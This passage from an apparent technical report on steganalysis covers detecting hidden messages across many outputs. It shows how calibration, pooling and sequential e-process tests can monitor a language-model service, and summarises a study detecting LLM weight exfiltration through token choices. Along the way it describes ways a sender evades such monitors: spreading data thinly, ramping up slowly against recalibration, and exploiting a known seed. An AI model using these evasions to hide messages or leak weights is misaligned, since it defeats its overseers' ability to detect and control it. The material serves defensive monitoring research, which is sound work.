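The function κ, called a kernel, measures how similar two pictures are. If both actors' pictures come from the same distribution, they are as similar across the two collections as within each, so the terms cancel on average. With the simplest kernel, the result depends only on each collection's average point. Other kernels also respond to differences in spread and to a few extreme pictures.

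Finally, the local outlier factor compares an actor's distance from its nearest neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. If an actor lies 6 units from its neighbours on average, and each of them lies 2 units from its own, the factor is 3. An actor in the middle of a cluster has a factor of about 1. (The exact definition lengthens some very short distances to make the factor more stable.) The monitor ranks the actors from the highest factor to the lowest.

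Ker and Pevný (2012), in *Identifying a steganographer in realistic and heterogeneous data sets*, introduced this ranking to replace an earlier clustering method and found it more accurate. They tested it on up to 4,000 actors with up to 200 pictures each. The pictures came from more than four million public images they had collected from over 70,000 users of a social network who gave Oxford University as their affiliation. They left in the collages and artificial images that a real monitor would also encounter.

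Pevný reports later tests, each repeated 500 times, with 100, 400 or 1,600 randomly chosen actors and 100 pictures from each. One actor's pictures contained hidden data. When the sender used the program F5 and hid more than about 0.15 bits per usable number in the image file, the method identified the guilty actor. As the payload shrank below that level, the guilty actor's average rank gradually approached that of a random guess. The best kernel depended on how the sender spread the data, as the best pooling rule does.

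More detailed features did worse at first because they picked up too much irrelevant variation. With a set of 7,850 features, an F5 sender who packed a payload of 0.1 bits into as few pictures as possible had an average rank of 40 out of 100, where random guessing would give 50.5. The researchers then used examples of clean and stego pictures to find the combinations of features that react to hidden data, which improved the average rank to 1.6. Examples from four other hiding programs gave average ranks between 1.9 and 8.8, so the strongest results used training data, though not necessarily from the sender's program. The wrong examples could also make detection worse. When the F5 sender spread the data over all the pictures, examples from JPHide gave an average rank of 26, compared with 9.5 without examples.

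If the monitor in the invented service ranks the 10,000 accounts by their totals after one day, the guilty account typically comes about ninth. Its average rank is about 128, which is misleading because a few unlucky days, when the account ranks far lower, distort the average. If the monitor ranks the accounts by their totals after a week, the guilty account is almost certain to come first.

The ranking always puts someone first, even when everyone is innocent, so a reviewer can use it to decide where to start but not whether there is anything to find. The experiments placed exactly one guilty actor in every group, and the project did not cover how to tell whether a network contained any. The ranking may also miss guilty actors when there are many of them. With ten neighbours per actor, as in these tests, a dozen senders whose pictures all changed in the same way could become one another's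 neighbours and look ordinary. A user may also rank high because of an unusual camera, which Pevný describes as the main cause of false accusations.

### Adding a profile of the user

Knowledge about a user can also improve the scoring of each text before pooling. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists a framework for social networks that combines features of a post's content with features of its context. *UP4LS* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) adds a profile of the person who supposedly wrote the post.

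UP4LS builds the profile from three kinds of features. Habits include sentence length, punctuation and parts of speech. Psychology covers emotion, subjectivity and exaggeration, which the program detects partly from repeated letters. Focus means the topics of the posts and whether they contain links. A neural network combines these with features of the text itself and labels the post as clean or stego.

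The researchers collected posts from ten celebrities on Twitter and generated stego posts with a language model. One training set had about 2,000 clean posts and ten stego posts per user. Average accuracy was 73 per cent with the content alone and 89 per cent with the profile. When clean posts outnumbered stego posts by 500 to 1 in training, the profile raised accuracy from 57 to 83 per cent. The paper's headline gain of 25 percentage points is less informative because it includes two older detectors that had labelled almost every post as clean.

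Only the training data was imbalanced. Half of the test posts were stego, and the paper reports accuracy and F1 instead of a false-positive rate. UP4LS also classifies posts one at a time and needs some labelled stego posts for training.

A more basic problem for monitoring a model is that the clean posts came from celebrities and the stego posts from a machine, so a detector could succeed by noticing that a post didn't sound like the celebrity. UP4LS notes, for example, that generated posts are unlikely to contain links. This difference disappears when a model writes both the clean and the stego outputs. A profile of one account's normal clean outputs could still be useful, but UP4LS didn't test that.

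### Apple's threshold of thirty matches

Apple designed an account-level threshold for a very large service, but later abandoned the plan. In August 2021, it proposed checking photographs being uploaded to iCloud against a database of known images of child sexual abuse. The system would compare perceptual hashes, which are short codes meant to stay the same when someone crops or resizes a picture (Apple, 2021). No one would review an account until it had about 30 matches. Below that number, encryption would prevent Apple from seeing or counting the matches.

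Apple had tested the hash on 100 million harmless photographs and found three false matches. To be safe, it assumed a false-match rate of one in a million. Apple calls this margin two orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of about 33. It then chose the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion.

At one false match per million photographs, an innocent user with 100,000 photographs has a nearly 10 per cent chance of at least one false match. If false matches are independent, the chance that this user reaches a threshold of eight matches per account is below one in a trillion. A threshold of 30 keeps the chance below one in a trillion for any collection of up to about 5.8 million photographs.

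Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters* criticizes the assumptions behind the one in a trillion figure, objecting that little is known about the test photographs and that the hash may not work equally well on all kinds of image. Only about 500,000 of the photographs were adult pornography, for instance. Apple found no false matches among these, but this result is compatible with a rate of up to about six in a million. The threshold leaves room for such an error. For a collection of 100,000 photographs, the rate would have to be about 58 times what Apple assumed before the chance of reaching the threshold by mistake rose to one in a trillion. Dependence between photographs is a more serious worry, because if someone takes 30 nearly identical shots of the same scene, one chance resemblance could produce all 30 matches.

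In addition to counting matches, Apple planned to check them with a second, independent hash before a person looked at them, as the blog Educated Guesswork describes. The objections to the system went beyond accuracy. According to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021), critics including the Electronic Frontier Foundation feared that governments could use it for mass surveillance.

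Apple's plan depended on matching known images. Each match was already strong evidence, and innocent accounts had almost no matches, so the same required number of matches could work for small and large collections. A monitor looking for unknown hidden messages has much weaker evidence. To copy Apple's design, the invented service would need a threshold of about 4.75 for single outputs, which gives a false-positive rate of one in a million. At that threshold, the guilty account would take more than eight years to collect 30 alarms.

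A lower threshold for single outputs would produce alarms faster, but it would do so in innocent accounts too. At a threshold of 2, the guilty account has about 36 alarms a day, while a clean account with 2,000 outputs has about 46. On most days, a fixed limit of 40 would flag the busy innocent account and miss the guilty one. The monitor therefore has to compare each account's count or total with what is normal for the number of outputs that account receives.

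## Calibrating the monitor on clean outputs

The thresholds for accounts and conversations assumed that clean scores follow the standard normal curve exactly. A real monitor has to be calibrated, which means estimating that curve from outputs believed to be clean. Errors in the estimate that are too small to matter for single outputs can make a test that pools thousands of outputs unreliable. Nearly all the experiments with very low false-positive rates have used images, so the guidance for text comes mostly from calculations for the invented service.

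### How much clean data a low rate needs

If a detector's false-positive rate is f, the chance that it raises no alarm on n independent clean outputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a rate of 1 in 100,000 and 300,000 outputs, that chance is about 5 per cent. So if 300,000 clean outputs produce no alarm, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. In general, if n clean outputs produce no alarm, the tester can claim with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

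A detector's false-alarm rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass such a test reliably. At half the limit, 1 in 200,000, the detector raises 1.5 alarms on average in 300,000 outputs and has only a 22 per cent chance of raising none. If it raises one alarm, the tester needs a sample of about 474,000 outputs to support the same claim. The tester also has to fix the sample size beforehand, because adding outputs until the result looks good makes the claim too easy to reach.

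Small tests give very imprecise estimates of the false-alarm rate. Dimgba and Williams found one false alarm in 104 clean responses, which is compatible with any rate from about 0.02 to 5 per cent. In the invented service, rates in that range would produce between 2,400 and 520,000 false alarms a day.

Measuring a false-alarm rate takes more data than showing that it is below some limit. With 100 false alarms in the sample, the estimate is accurate to within about 20 per cent.

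| False-positive rate | Clean outputs without an alarm needed to support a rate below this | Clean outputs needed to measure it within about 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 million |

The invented service produces ten million outputs a day, so one day's traffic would be enough for the third row if it were known to be clean. Much lower rates would require too many outputs to be practical. In *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)*, Levecque, Klein and colleagues estimate that a rate of one in a billion requires more than ten billion images.

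Estimating a false-positive rate for groups of outputs requires clean groups, which are scarcer than clean outputs. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 for accounts, the service would need to test 30,000 clean accounts without an alarm, but it has only 10,000. It could test the same accounts on three different days, but a user with unusual habits will probably have unusual totals on all three, so these 30,000 totals provide less evidence than totals from 30,000 different users.

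The monitor could also build artificial accounts by drawing 1,000 outputs at random from many clean users. Ker did something similar when he drew all his clean batches from the same 14,000 photographs. Artificial accounts show how much the total varies by chance. But whatever one real user's outputs have in common is a likely cause of false alarms, and mixing the users removes it.

Research on text steganalysis has paid little attention to very low false-positive rates. Nearly 90 per cent of the work surveyed by Wang and colleagues uses tweets, film reviews and news, and the performance measures are accuracy, precision, recall and F1. None of these measures shows how a detector behaves at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

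### Estimating rates beyond the data

If the people running a monitor can't collect enough clean data, they can fit a curve to the data they have and estimate the false-positive rate from its tail. Ker did this because 10,000 clean batches are too few to measure a rate below 1 in 10,000 directly. He used the curves that theory predicted: a normal curve for counts, a heavier-tailed family for averages and a scaled chi-squared curve for the likelihood ratio. The fits were good, but he wrote that he would have preferred not to fit curves that might not be exact.

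For example, suppose clean scores follow Student's t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. Suppose also that the curve is scaled so that exactly 1 per cent of scores exceed 2.33, as on the normal curve. An operator who assumes the scores are normal would set the threshold at 4.26 and expect 100 false alarms a day on single outputs, but the monitor would raise about 2,400. A calibration sample of 1,000 outputs would probably not reveal the mistake, because 78 per cent of such samples contain no score above 4.26.

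Pooling largely cures this particular problem. When the monitor adds up 1,000 independent scores from the heavier-tailed curve, the total is very close to normal. At the account threshold of 3.72 standard deviations, the false-positive rate rises by less than 1 per cent, provided that the monitor has measured the mean and standard deviation of the scores correctly. (Much heavier tails, like those of Ker's detector, would still cause trouble unless the monitor clipped the scores.)

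Butora and Bas, in *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, found a case where extrapolation worked well for single images. They trained a neural network on the rounding errors that appear when a program decompresses a JPEG file saved at the highest quality. For clean images, the network's raw output closely followed a normal distribution, so they could calculate a threshold for any false-positive rate. On clean images, the actual rate stayed close to the calculated one down to 1 in 10,000. Their test set had 40,000 images, so at that rate the check depends on about four false alarms.

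They also found how the curve changes with image size. After they removed the artificial borders that such networks usually add, the mean stayed the same for all sizes and the variance fell predictably as images grew. They could then set thresholds for new sizes without retraining. A similar rule would be useful for responses of different lengths, but the result depends on a peculiarity of JPEG files at one quality setting, and text has no obvious equivalent.

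### Training a detector to raise few false alarms

Pevný and Ker (2015), in *Towards dependable steganalysis*, tried to reduce false positives during training. They started with 100 million Flickr images and selected those with a known camera and one compression setting. Their test set contained 4,062,128 clean images and 407,417 with hidden data, from 43,026 users. A program called nsF5 embedded the hidden data, which took up a large share of each image's capacity.

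Most classifiers learn to minimise errors on equal numbers of clean and stego images, which gives false positives and misses equal weight. Pevný and Ker instead aimed for the lowest false-positive rate at which the detector still catches half the stego images. A count of false positives is hard to minimise directly, so they tried several smooth penalties, including one that grew exponentially as a clean image's score rose.

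A single classifier trained with the exponential penalty had a false-positive rate of 987 per million on new images, compared with 252 for a standard method, because it had overfitted the training images. Combining 300 simple classifiers, each of which used only 100 of an image's 22,510 features, limited the overfitting and made the exponential penalty the best choice.

Pevný and Ker also changed the thresholds. Normally each classifier uses the threshold that gives it the fewest errors overall, and the majority vote decides. They instead gave every classifier the same false-positive rate and let the number of votes needed for an alarm differ from a simple majority. The table gives their results on the test set. The last column shows how many false alarms each version would raise on the invented service's ten million daily outputs if it worked equally well on text.

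| Version | Stego images missed | False-positive rate | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, usual thresholds | 0.1% | 1 in 110 | 90,700 |
| Standard training, new thresholds | 46% | 1 in 3,100 | 3,260 |
| Exponential penalty, new thresholds | 51% | 1 in 18,000 | 556 |

The first version is excellent by the usual measures, but only about 1 in 900 of its alarms would be true in the service. The last version misses half the messages, yet about 1 in 12 of its alarms would be true. The last version's false-positive rate is also unusually well measured, because it corresponds to about 226 false alarms. If those false alarms were independent, the true rate for such images lies between about 1 in 16,000 and 1 in 21,000.

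However, these messages were easy to detect. Pevný and Ker themselves called the hiding method "lousy", and smaller payloads would have been much harder to detect at this false-positive rate. A score trained this way is also not necessarily the best one for pooling.

### A small bias looks like a thin message

Ker's detector had an average error of only 0.00018 on the photographs he used, where 1 means a picture filled to capacity. Errors of 0.005 or more were common on some other kinds of picture, such as colour pictures that had never been compressed. An error of 0.005 is five times the smallest payload in his main experiment. If a detector overestimates every picture's payload by 0.005, the scores look the same as if a sender had used 0.5 per cent of every picture's capacity.

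Suppose clean scores in the invented service average 0.01 instead of 0. For single outputs and a threshold of 4.26, this raises the number of false alarms by less than 5 per cent. For account totals, with the threshold set to give one expected false alarm, the increase is larger over longer periods.

| Outputs pooled | Rise in a clean account's total, in standard deviations | Expected false alarms |
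|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.3 | 3 |
| 7 days | 0.8 | 20 |
| 30 days | 1.7 | 235 |
| 365 days | 6.0 | 9,900 |

After a year, the monitor would accuse nearly everyone.

The monitor can reduce the bias by measuring the average clean score more accurately. With M clean outputs in the calibration sample, the measured average has a typical error of 1/√M, so 10,000 outputs give a typical error of 0.01, the same as the bias in the table. An error of 1/√M shifts the total for a group of N outputs by about √(N/M) standard deviations. To keep this shift to a tenth of a standard deviation, the sample must be 100 times as large as the group, or 100,000 outputs for a day's total and 700,000 for a week's.

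A larger sample helps only if it resembles the outputs under test. The bias of Ker's detector varied with the source of the pictures, and he suggested two ways to cope when the right clean data is missing. One is to decide how large a natural bias could be and subtract that amount before testing. If the invented service allows for a bias of 0.05, it subtracts 50 from each account's daily total. The chance of catching the guilty account in a day then falls from 29 to 1.6 per cent, though with a week's total it is still 68 per cent. But a sender who hides 50 or fewer messages a day is safe however long the monitor collects data.

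Ker's other suggestion was to add an unknown bias to the likelihood ratio test for both clean and guilty batches. The test then looks for a separate cluster of high scores instead of a rise in all of them. It could detect 25 outputs with a shift of 4 among an account's 1,000, but not a shift of 0.1 in every output. Neither remedy detects a message spread thinly over every output, because its effect on the scores is indistinguishable from a bias.

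### Outputs that resemble one another

The noise in a total grows in proportion to √N only if the scores are independent. If every pair of an account's scores has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the total is

N × [1 + (N − 1)ρ],

and the outputs carry only as much information as

N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 outputs and a correlation of 0.01, the effective number is 91. Such a weak correlation would be invisible in a plot of one score against another.

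In the invented service, this correlation raises the standard deviation of a clean account's daily total from 31.6 to about 105. If the monitor keeps its old threshold, it will raise about 1,300 false alarms a day instead of one. Raising the threshold to get back to one a day reduces the chance of catching the guilty account from 29 per cent to about 0.3 per cent. Collecting outputs for longer hardly helps when the correlation extends over the whole period, because the effective number of independent outputs can never exceed 1/ρ, or 100, and a week's 7,000 outputs are already equivalent to 99.

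Correlation that exists only within conversations reduces the effective number of outputs much less. If an account has 50 conversations of 20 outputs each, and scores have a correlation of 0.01 within a conversation but none between conversations, the effective number is 840 out of 1,000, because each new conversation adds independent evidence. Calibration must therefore estimate which outputs have correlated scores as well as how strong the correlation is.

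The easiest way to measure the combined effect of dependence between scores and differences between users is to calibrate on whole accounts. If the totals of clean accounts vary more than independent scores would allow, the excess variation is due to that combined effect. Measuring it takes less data than measuring the rate of a rare false alarm. With 10,000 accounts, one day of data is enough to measure the standard deviation of the totals to within about 1.4 per cent.

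Levecque and colleagues encountered a problem of this kind within single images. Like Butora and Bas, they used the rounding errors of JPEG files at the highest quality. An image consists of blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and for each of the 64 positions in a block, they compared the errors with the curve that theory predicts. They applied the Bonferroni correction to the 64 results. The false-positive rate stayed within the promised limit on a million artificial images with independent random pixels, but exceeded it on 70,000 real clean images.

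They suspected that neighbouring pixels in smooth areas, such as a clear sky, were too similar for their errors to be independent. The theoretical curve was also inexact because the errors varied slightly more at some positions than at others. So they discarded the smooth blocks and compared each image's errors with those from about 100 known clean images rather than the theoretical curve. The false-positive rate then stayed within the limit.

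The remedy left about 3 per cent of images with too few blocks to judge. The detector was also far weaker at low false-positive rates than an existing score that has no such guarantee. A monitor for text could copy the general approach by leaving out boilerplate, such as standard greetings and disclaimers, and comparing the rest with real clean responses. Nobody seems to have tested whether that would be enough.

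### When the source of the outputs changes

Image researchers speak of cover source mismatch when a detector is applied to clean material from a different source than the one it was trained on. According to Levecque and colleagues, a detector that works well on photographs processed with one program can fail completely on photographs processed with another, even when the pictures look almost the same.

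For a monitor of model outputs, the source includes the topic, the language, the user's habits and the version of the model. Suppose the calibration sample contained no code, code scores 0.2 higher on average than other text, and 5 per cent of the outputs are code. The overall average is then 0.01 too high, the same bias as before, but all of the excess comes from code. An account that asks only for code has a daily total 6.3 standard deviations above the clean average, so the monitor would flag it on more than 99 per cent of days. If the service has 100 such accounts, they produce about 100 false alarms every day.

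Some innocent practices, such as watermarking, resemble hiding a message even more closely. *Steganalysis in the Presence of Watermarked Images* (Le, Graf and Franz, 2013) points out that detectors can mistake a watermark, which identifies a picture's owner, for a hidden message. Only a few per cent of pictures online were watermarked, but they greatly outnumbered any pictures with hidden messages, so false alarms on them could make a detector useless. The same could happen to a text monitor if the company began to watermark its model's responses by slightly favouring certain words.

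Pevný reports an experiment on how much the source of the photographs matters. It used 9,000 photographs from each of nine people on a photo-sharing site. A standard classifier had a false-positive rate of 2.0 per cent on new photographs by the person whose photographs it was trained on, and 16.5 per cent on photographs by another person.

The project tested several remedies. One was to have eight classifiers, each trained on a different person's photographs, vote on the photographs of a ninth person. The average error was 4.4 per cent, but it ranged from 0.6 per cent for one person to 13.7 per cent for another. Using only the classifier that seemed to suit each picture best raised the average error to 5.6 or 6.5 per cent, depending on how the researchers chose the classifier.

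Centring worked better for the hardest cases. It subtracts the average of a person's clean pictures from each of their pictures, so that everyone has the same baseline. The average error of the vote fell to 3.9 per cent, and the worst error fell from 13.7 to 7.8 per cent, but the error rose for four of the nine people. Centring also requires some clean pictures from each person, which a monitor may not have.

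In the hypothetical service, centring by topic would remove the false alarms caused by code, but every source would need its own calibration sample. Fifty languages, 20 topics and five model versions make 5,000 combinations. If each needs 40,000 clean outputs to measure its average to within 0.01, the total is 200 million, or twenty days of traffic even if all combinations were equally common. Most would be rare, so the monitor would have to merge similar ones, which would introduce some bias.

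Another remedy was a detector that can leave a picture unclassified. It has two parts, one trained to recognise clean pictures and the other to recognise stego pictures. If only one part recognises a picture, the detector classifies it accordingly. The detector leaves the picture unclassified if neither part recognises it, because it is unlike anything in the training data, or if both do, because the evidence is contradictory.

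On photographs by unfamiliar people, this reduced the false-positive rate from 16.5 to 2.8 per cent, but the detector gave no verdict on 54 per cent of the pictures. If this happened equally often for clean and stego pictures, the false-positive rate on the rest was about 6 per cent. In a pooled test, the monitor can score an output without a verdict as zero. It should still record how many such outputs there are, because a sender who learns which outputs the detector can't classify could put all the messages in them.

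Wang and colleagues state that transductive learning solves the mismatch problem for text. In this method, the detector learns from the unlabelled texts it will judge as well as from labelled examples. The claim is probably too strong for a monitor, since the results they compile are accuracies on standard laboratory collections and do not show what happens to very low false-positive rates.

A monitor can also use a permutation test instead of a theoretical curve. The test compares an account's total with the totals of many sets of 1,000 outputs drawn at random from all accounts. If 4 of 9,999 random sets have a total at least as high, the p-value is 5 in 10,000, because the account's own set is included in both counts. The random sets should match the account in language, topic, length and model version, or the test will detect those differences instead of hidden messages.

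Drawing single outputs at random also removes any dependence between outputs from the same account. In the example with a correlation of 0.01, the random sets would have a standard deviation of about 32, while real clean accounts have one of 105, so the test would raise nearly as many false alarms as before. Drawing whole conversations preserves the resemblance within each conversation, but not what all of a user's conversations have in common. Sometimes the monitor can compare an account's outputs with each other instead. For example, to check whether messages are going to one website, it can test whether the outputs sent there score higher than the account's other outputs on similar topics. The user's general style then affects both groups equally.

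A new version of the model can change the scores suddenly. If the average rises by 0.03, the expected number of false account alarms rises from one to about 28 a day. The change is easy to detect because the average over 10,000 outputs has a typical error of only 0.01, and the service produces that many in about a minute and a half. It is harder to tell whether the new version writes in a different style or hides a message in 3 per cent of its outputs. A monitor that recalibrates automatically will treat either as normal.

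### Hidden messages in the calibration data

Real traffic is the most realistic calibration data, but some of it may contain hidden messages. In the experiments Pevný describes, the researchers assumed that none of the pictures they downloaded from a social network contained hidden messages. They argued that hiding programs were hard to use, especially on sites that recompress every uploaded picture. If they were wrong, some apparent false positives were real detections and their detector was better than it seemed. If a monitor's threshold is set using such data, the same mistake makes the threshold too high.

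For single outputs in the invented service, hidden messages have a negligible effect on the measured false-positive rate. A day's traffic contains about 100 clean outputs with scores above 4.26, and the 100 hidden messages add only about 0.06 more on average. If the messages were strong enough that all 100 scored above 4.26, the measured rate would be about twice the true one.

A single guilty sender can distort an account-level threshold. After a week, the guilty account's total is about 8.4 standard deviations above the clean average. If the monitor treats all accounts as clean and sets the threshold at the highest total, that total will almost certainly be the guilty account's. The sender would then have an even chance of escaping detection the following week, whereas the usual threshold of 3.72 would almost certainly catch them. The monitor can avoid this by estimating the centre and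 spread of clean totals from the middle half of the accounts, which one extreme account hardly affects. It must then extrapolate to the tail, with the risks described above.

If messages are common, the calibration data contains the pattern the monitor is meant to detect, and centring can remove it completely. Suppose one model version hides a message in 1 per cent of its outputs, and this raises its average score by 0.01. Calibrating the monitor on that version's own outputs subtracts this increase, which was the evidence of the messages.

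A patient sender can exploit frequent recalibration in a similar way. Suppose the monitor compares each account's weekly total with its total from the week before, and the sender starts by hiding 10 messages a day and adds 10 more every week. Each week's total is then only about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the last, allowing for the noise in both. After ten weeks the sender is hiding 100 messages a day, and a comparison with the week before the first hidden message would show a difference of 5.9 standard deviations. A monitor that recalibrates should therefore also keep an old reference sample, although it becomes less useful whenever the model or the user's habits change.

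Clean data from a trusted source avoids the problem if the monitor can get it. If only the server is compromised, a copy of the model on a trusted server can supply clean data by answering the same prompts, so that the responses match the traffic in topic and language. If an attacker has tampered with the model's weights, the copy will hide messages too. An earlier version of the model may be free of tampering, but the difference in style between versions may change the scores more than hidden messages would. Tests that run continuously need the same clean reference, and the effect of any error in it accumulates for as long as they run.

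## Testing continuously as outputs arrive

A monitor that collects a week of outputs before testing them gives the sender a week to send hidden messages before any check. Repeating the test after every output and stopping at the first alarm can shorten this delay, but it also produces more false alarms. A threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent for one test allows a much higher chance of at least one over a series of tests.

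### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the monitor adds up an account's scores as they arrive and divides the running total by its standard deviation. On clean outputs, the result has a standard normal distribution at any given moment, but it drifts up and down as scores arrive. It is therefore much more likely to cross the threshold at some point than to be above it at any given moment. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* cites 1969 calculations by Armitage and colleagues for a test with a 5 per cent false-positive rate. Repeating the test five times as data accumulate gives a 14 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The chance rises to 37 per cent after 100 tests and 53 per cent after 1,000.

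The chance of a false alarm grows slowly because successive tests share most of their data, but it keeps growing because new data gradually outweighs the old. The standardised total after 10,000 outputs has a correlation of only 0.1 with the total after 100, so each hundredfold increase in the data adds a nearly independent opportunity for a false alarm. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) points out that a false alarm is certain if the monitoring never ends.

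*Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) describes the same problem in the experiments that companies run to compare two versions of a web page. In one test, the two versions were identical, but the confidence shown on the dashboard still rose above 95 per cent at one point. A user could have stopped the test there and announced a winner. According to *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56 per cent of some 2,000 psychologists admitted in an anonymous survey that they too had checked whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data.

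A strict threshold slows the process but doesn't prevent it. In the invented service, testing each account's total once, at the end of a year, with a threshold of 3.72 standard deviations would wrongly flag about one of the 10,000 accounts. Checking the running totals every night would wrongly flag about 25 accounts during the year, and checking after every output would wrongly flag about 70.

When the number of looks at the data is known in advance, a stricter threshold for each look can keep the overall false-positive rate from rising. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* reports McPherson's figures for medical trials. Ten unadjusted looks raised a 5 per cent false-positive rate to nearly 20 per cent, and a limit of 1.07 per cent at each look brought it back to 5 per cent. Unlike a trial, a monitor that runs for as long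 as the service does has no planned final look.

### Wald's test and CUSUM

In the 1940s, Abraham Wald developed a test for factory inspectors that examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The test measures the evidence by multiplying the items' likelihood ratios. Suppose a warning event occurs in 5 per cent of clean responses and 20 per cent of stego responses. The event is four times as likely in a stego response as in a clean one (0.20/0.05), so each response with the event multiplies the evidence by 4. Each response without the event multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

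Wald's test stops when the evidence reaches either of two limits. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most about 0.5 per cent and the chance of a miss to about 10 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 180 and declares the source clean when it falls to 0.1. Fourteen responses without the event are enough for a clean verdict. A final verdict suits a batch of light bulbs, whose quality is settled before inspection starts, but it is less suitable for an account, which can start receiving hidden messages after it has passed the test.

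Ewan Page introduced CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, in 1954 to detect when a process that starts well goes wrong later. In its likelihood-ratio form, it multiplies the evidence in the same way but resets it to 1 whenever it falls below 1, so a long clean history can't count in a sender's favour. CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, so its users set the average time between false alarms instead of the chance of ever having one. With a threshold of 200, that average is at least 200 responses. The invented service handles ten million outputs a day, so it would need a threshold of ten million to be sure of averaging no more than one false alarm a day.

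### A bet against clean outputs

An e-process keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed limit, however often the monitor checks. It is like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets before each response that the warning event will occur. The odds are fair if the outputs are clean, so no betting strategy can be expected to make money on clean outputs. If the gambler gets rich anyway, the outputs probably aren't clean.

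For an event with a clean rate of q, each response multiplies the money by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the bet. On clean outputs A averages q, so the factor averages 1 whatever λ is. The gambler may change λ after every response, as long as the choice depends only on earlier responses and the money can't become negative.

The limit on false alarms comes from an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. If the outputs are clean, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. To see why, suppose the gambler quits on reaching 200. Quitting is another strategy, so the expected final amount is still at most 1. If the gambler reached 200 more often than once in 200 attempts on average, those wins alone would bring the expected amount above 1. A threshold of 200 therefore limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5 per cent,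 even if the monitor checks after every response forever.

If stego responses trigger the event at a rate r, the fixed bet that makes the money grow fastest is

λ = (r − q) / (q(1 − q)).

With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, λ is about 3.16. An event then multiplies the money by 4 and its absence by 0.84, exactly as in Wald's test. As Ramdas and colleagues explain, the likelihood ratio is always the best bet when both the clean and the stego distributions are known. On stego responses, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

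0.20 × ln 4 + 0.80 × ln 0.84 ≈ 0.14

per response. Since ln 200 is 5.3, the money reaches 200 after about 38 responses. Chance makes this time vary a good deal, with a standard deviation of nearly 30 responses. On clean responses, the gambler typically has about 0.03 units left after 38.

Being able to check the results at any time makes the test somewhat less sensitive. After exactly 38 responses, the gambler needs eight events to have 200 units, while a conventional test planned for 38 responses could raise an alarm at seven with the same 0.5 per cent limit. The conventional test would then have to stop, whereas the e-process can continue.

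A badly chosen bet can make the monitor miss the sender, though it doesn't cause extra false alarms. If stego responses triggered the event only 10 per cent of the time, a gambler who bet on 20 per cent would slowly lose money. The best bet for a rate of 10 per cent would take about 257 responses to reach 200. A monitor that doesn't know the rate can put half a unit on each bet and add up the results. The total is still an e-process, because an average of e-processes is an e-process even when they use the same data. Either half can raise the alarm alone by growing 400-fold, which takes about 43 responses at the higher rate and 290 at the lower one. The monitor must divide the money before it sees the outputs, because moving it afterwards to whichever bet had won would invalidate the limit on false alarms.

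### A running test for stolen weights

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr apply this method to a server that may be leaking data through its choice of tokens. A trusted machine replays the responses from their seeds, and the mismatches it finds are the evidence.

A mismatch alone is weak evidence, because between 41 and 87 per cent of complete honest responses contained at least one, depending on the model. The gap between the two leading candidates is more informative. Roughly 10 to 40 per cent of honest tokens failed to match where the gap was smallest, but fewer than 0.1 per cent did where it was widest. So for each response the monitor records seven yes-or-no events. The first is any mismatch, and each of the others requires a mismatch at a progressively wider gap, up to about 2.2 on the model's logit scale. The events describe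 the whole response, so it doesn't matter if the tokens within it depend on one another.

For each model, 125 honest responses were used to set the seven gaps and another 125 to measure how often each event occurs. Since the true rate could be higher than the measured one, the monitor uses an upper confidence bound on each event's rate. It then runs one e-process for each of the seven events and averages them. The monitor bets on an event only when its rate in earlier responses exceeds its bound, and the bet depends on how large the excess is. The monitor also limits the bets so that no single response can reduce the evidence by more than half.

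The alarm threshold is 200, which allows a 0.5 per cent chance of a false alarm. There is another 0.5 per cent chance that at least one of the seven bounds is too low. Together these guarantee at most a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm over the monitor's whole life. Averaging does little harm here too, because one event can trigger the alarm alone if its evidence reaches 1,400.

The prompts came from a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each of four open models, the server answered 250 new prompts twice, first honestly and then with hidden data. The researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 responses from each set and recorded when the monitor first raised an alarm. They tested one sender that didn't know the seed and another that did. The second sender is much harder to catch, because it knows which token an honest server would have sent. The last three columns of the table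 give the share of the second sender's streams that the monitor caught at three rates of leakage, with the bits per token in brackets.

| Model | Seed unknown: median responses before the alarm | Seed known: lowest rate | Seed known: middle rate | Seed known: highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 (0.10) | 0% (0.007) | 46% (0.018) | 100% (0.036) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 (0.16) | 0% (0.010) | 0% (0.024) | 2% (0.046) |
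| Qwen3-32B | 9 (0.18) | 6% (0.010) | 100% (0.026) | 100% (0.047) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 (0.12) | 0% (0.007) | 0% (0.017) | 0% (0.030) |

The monitor detected the sender that lacked the seed in every stream and raised no alarm on any clean stream. If the altered responses were about as long as the honest ones, this sender had leaked between 130 and 740 bits (less than 100 bytes) by the median alarm.

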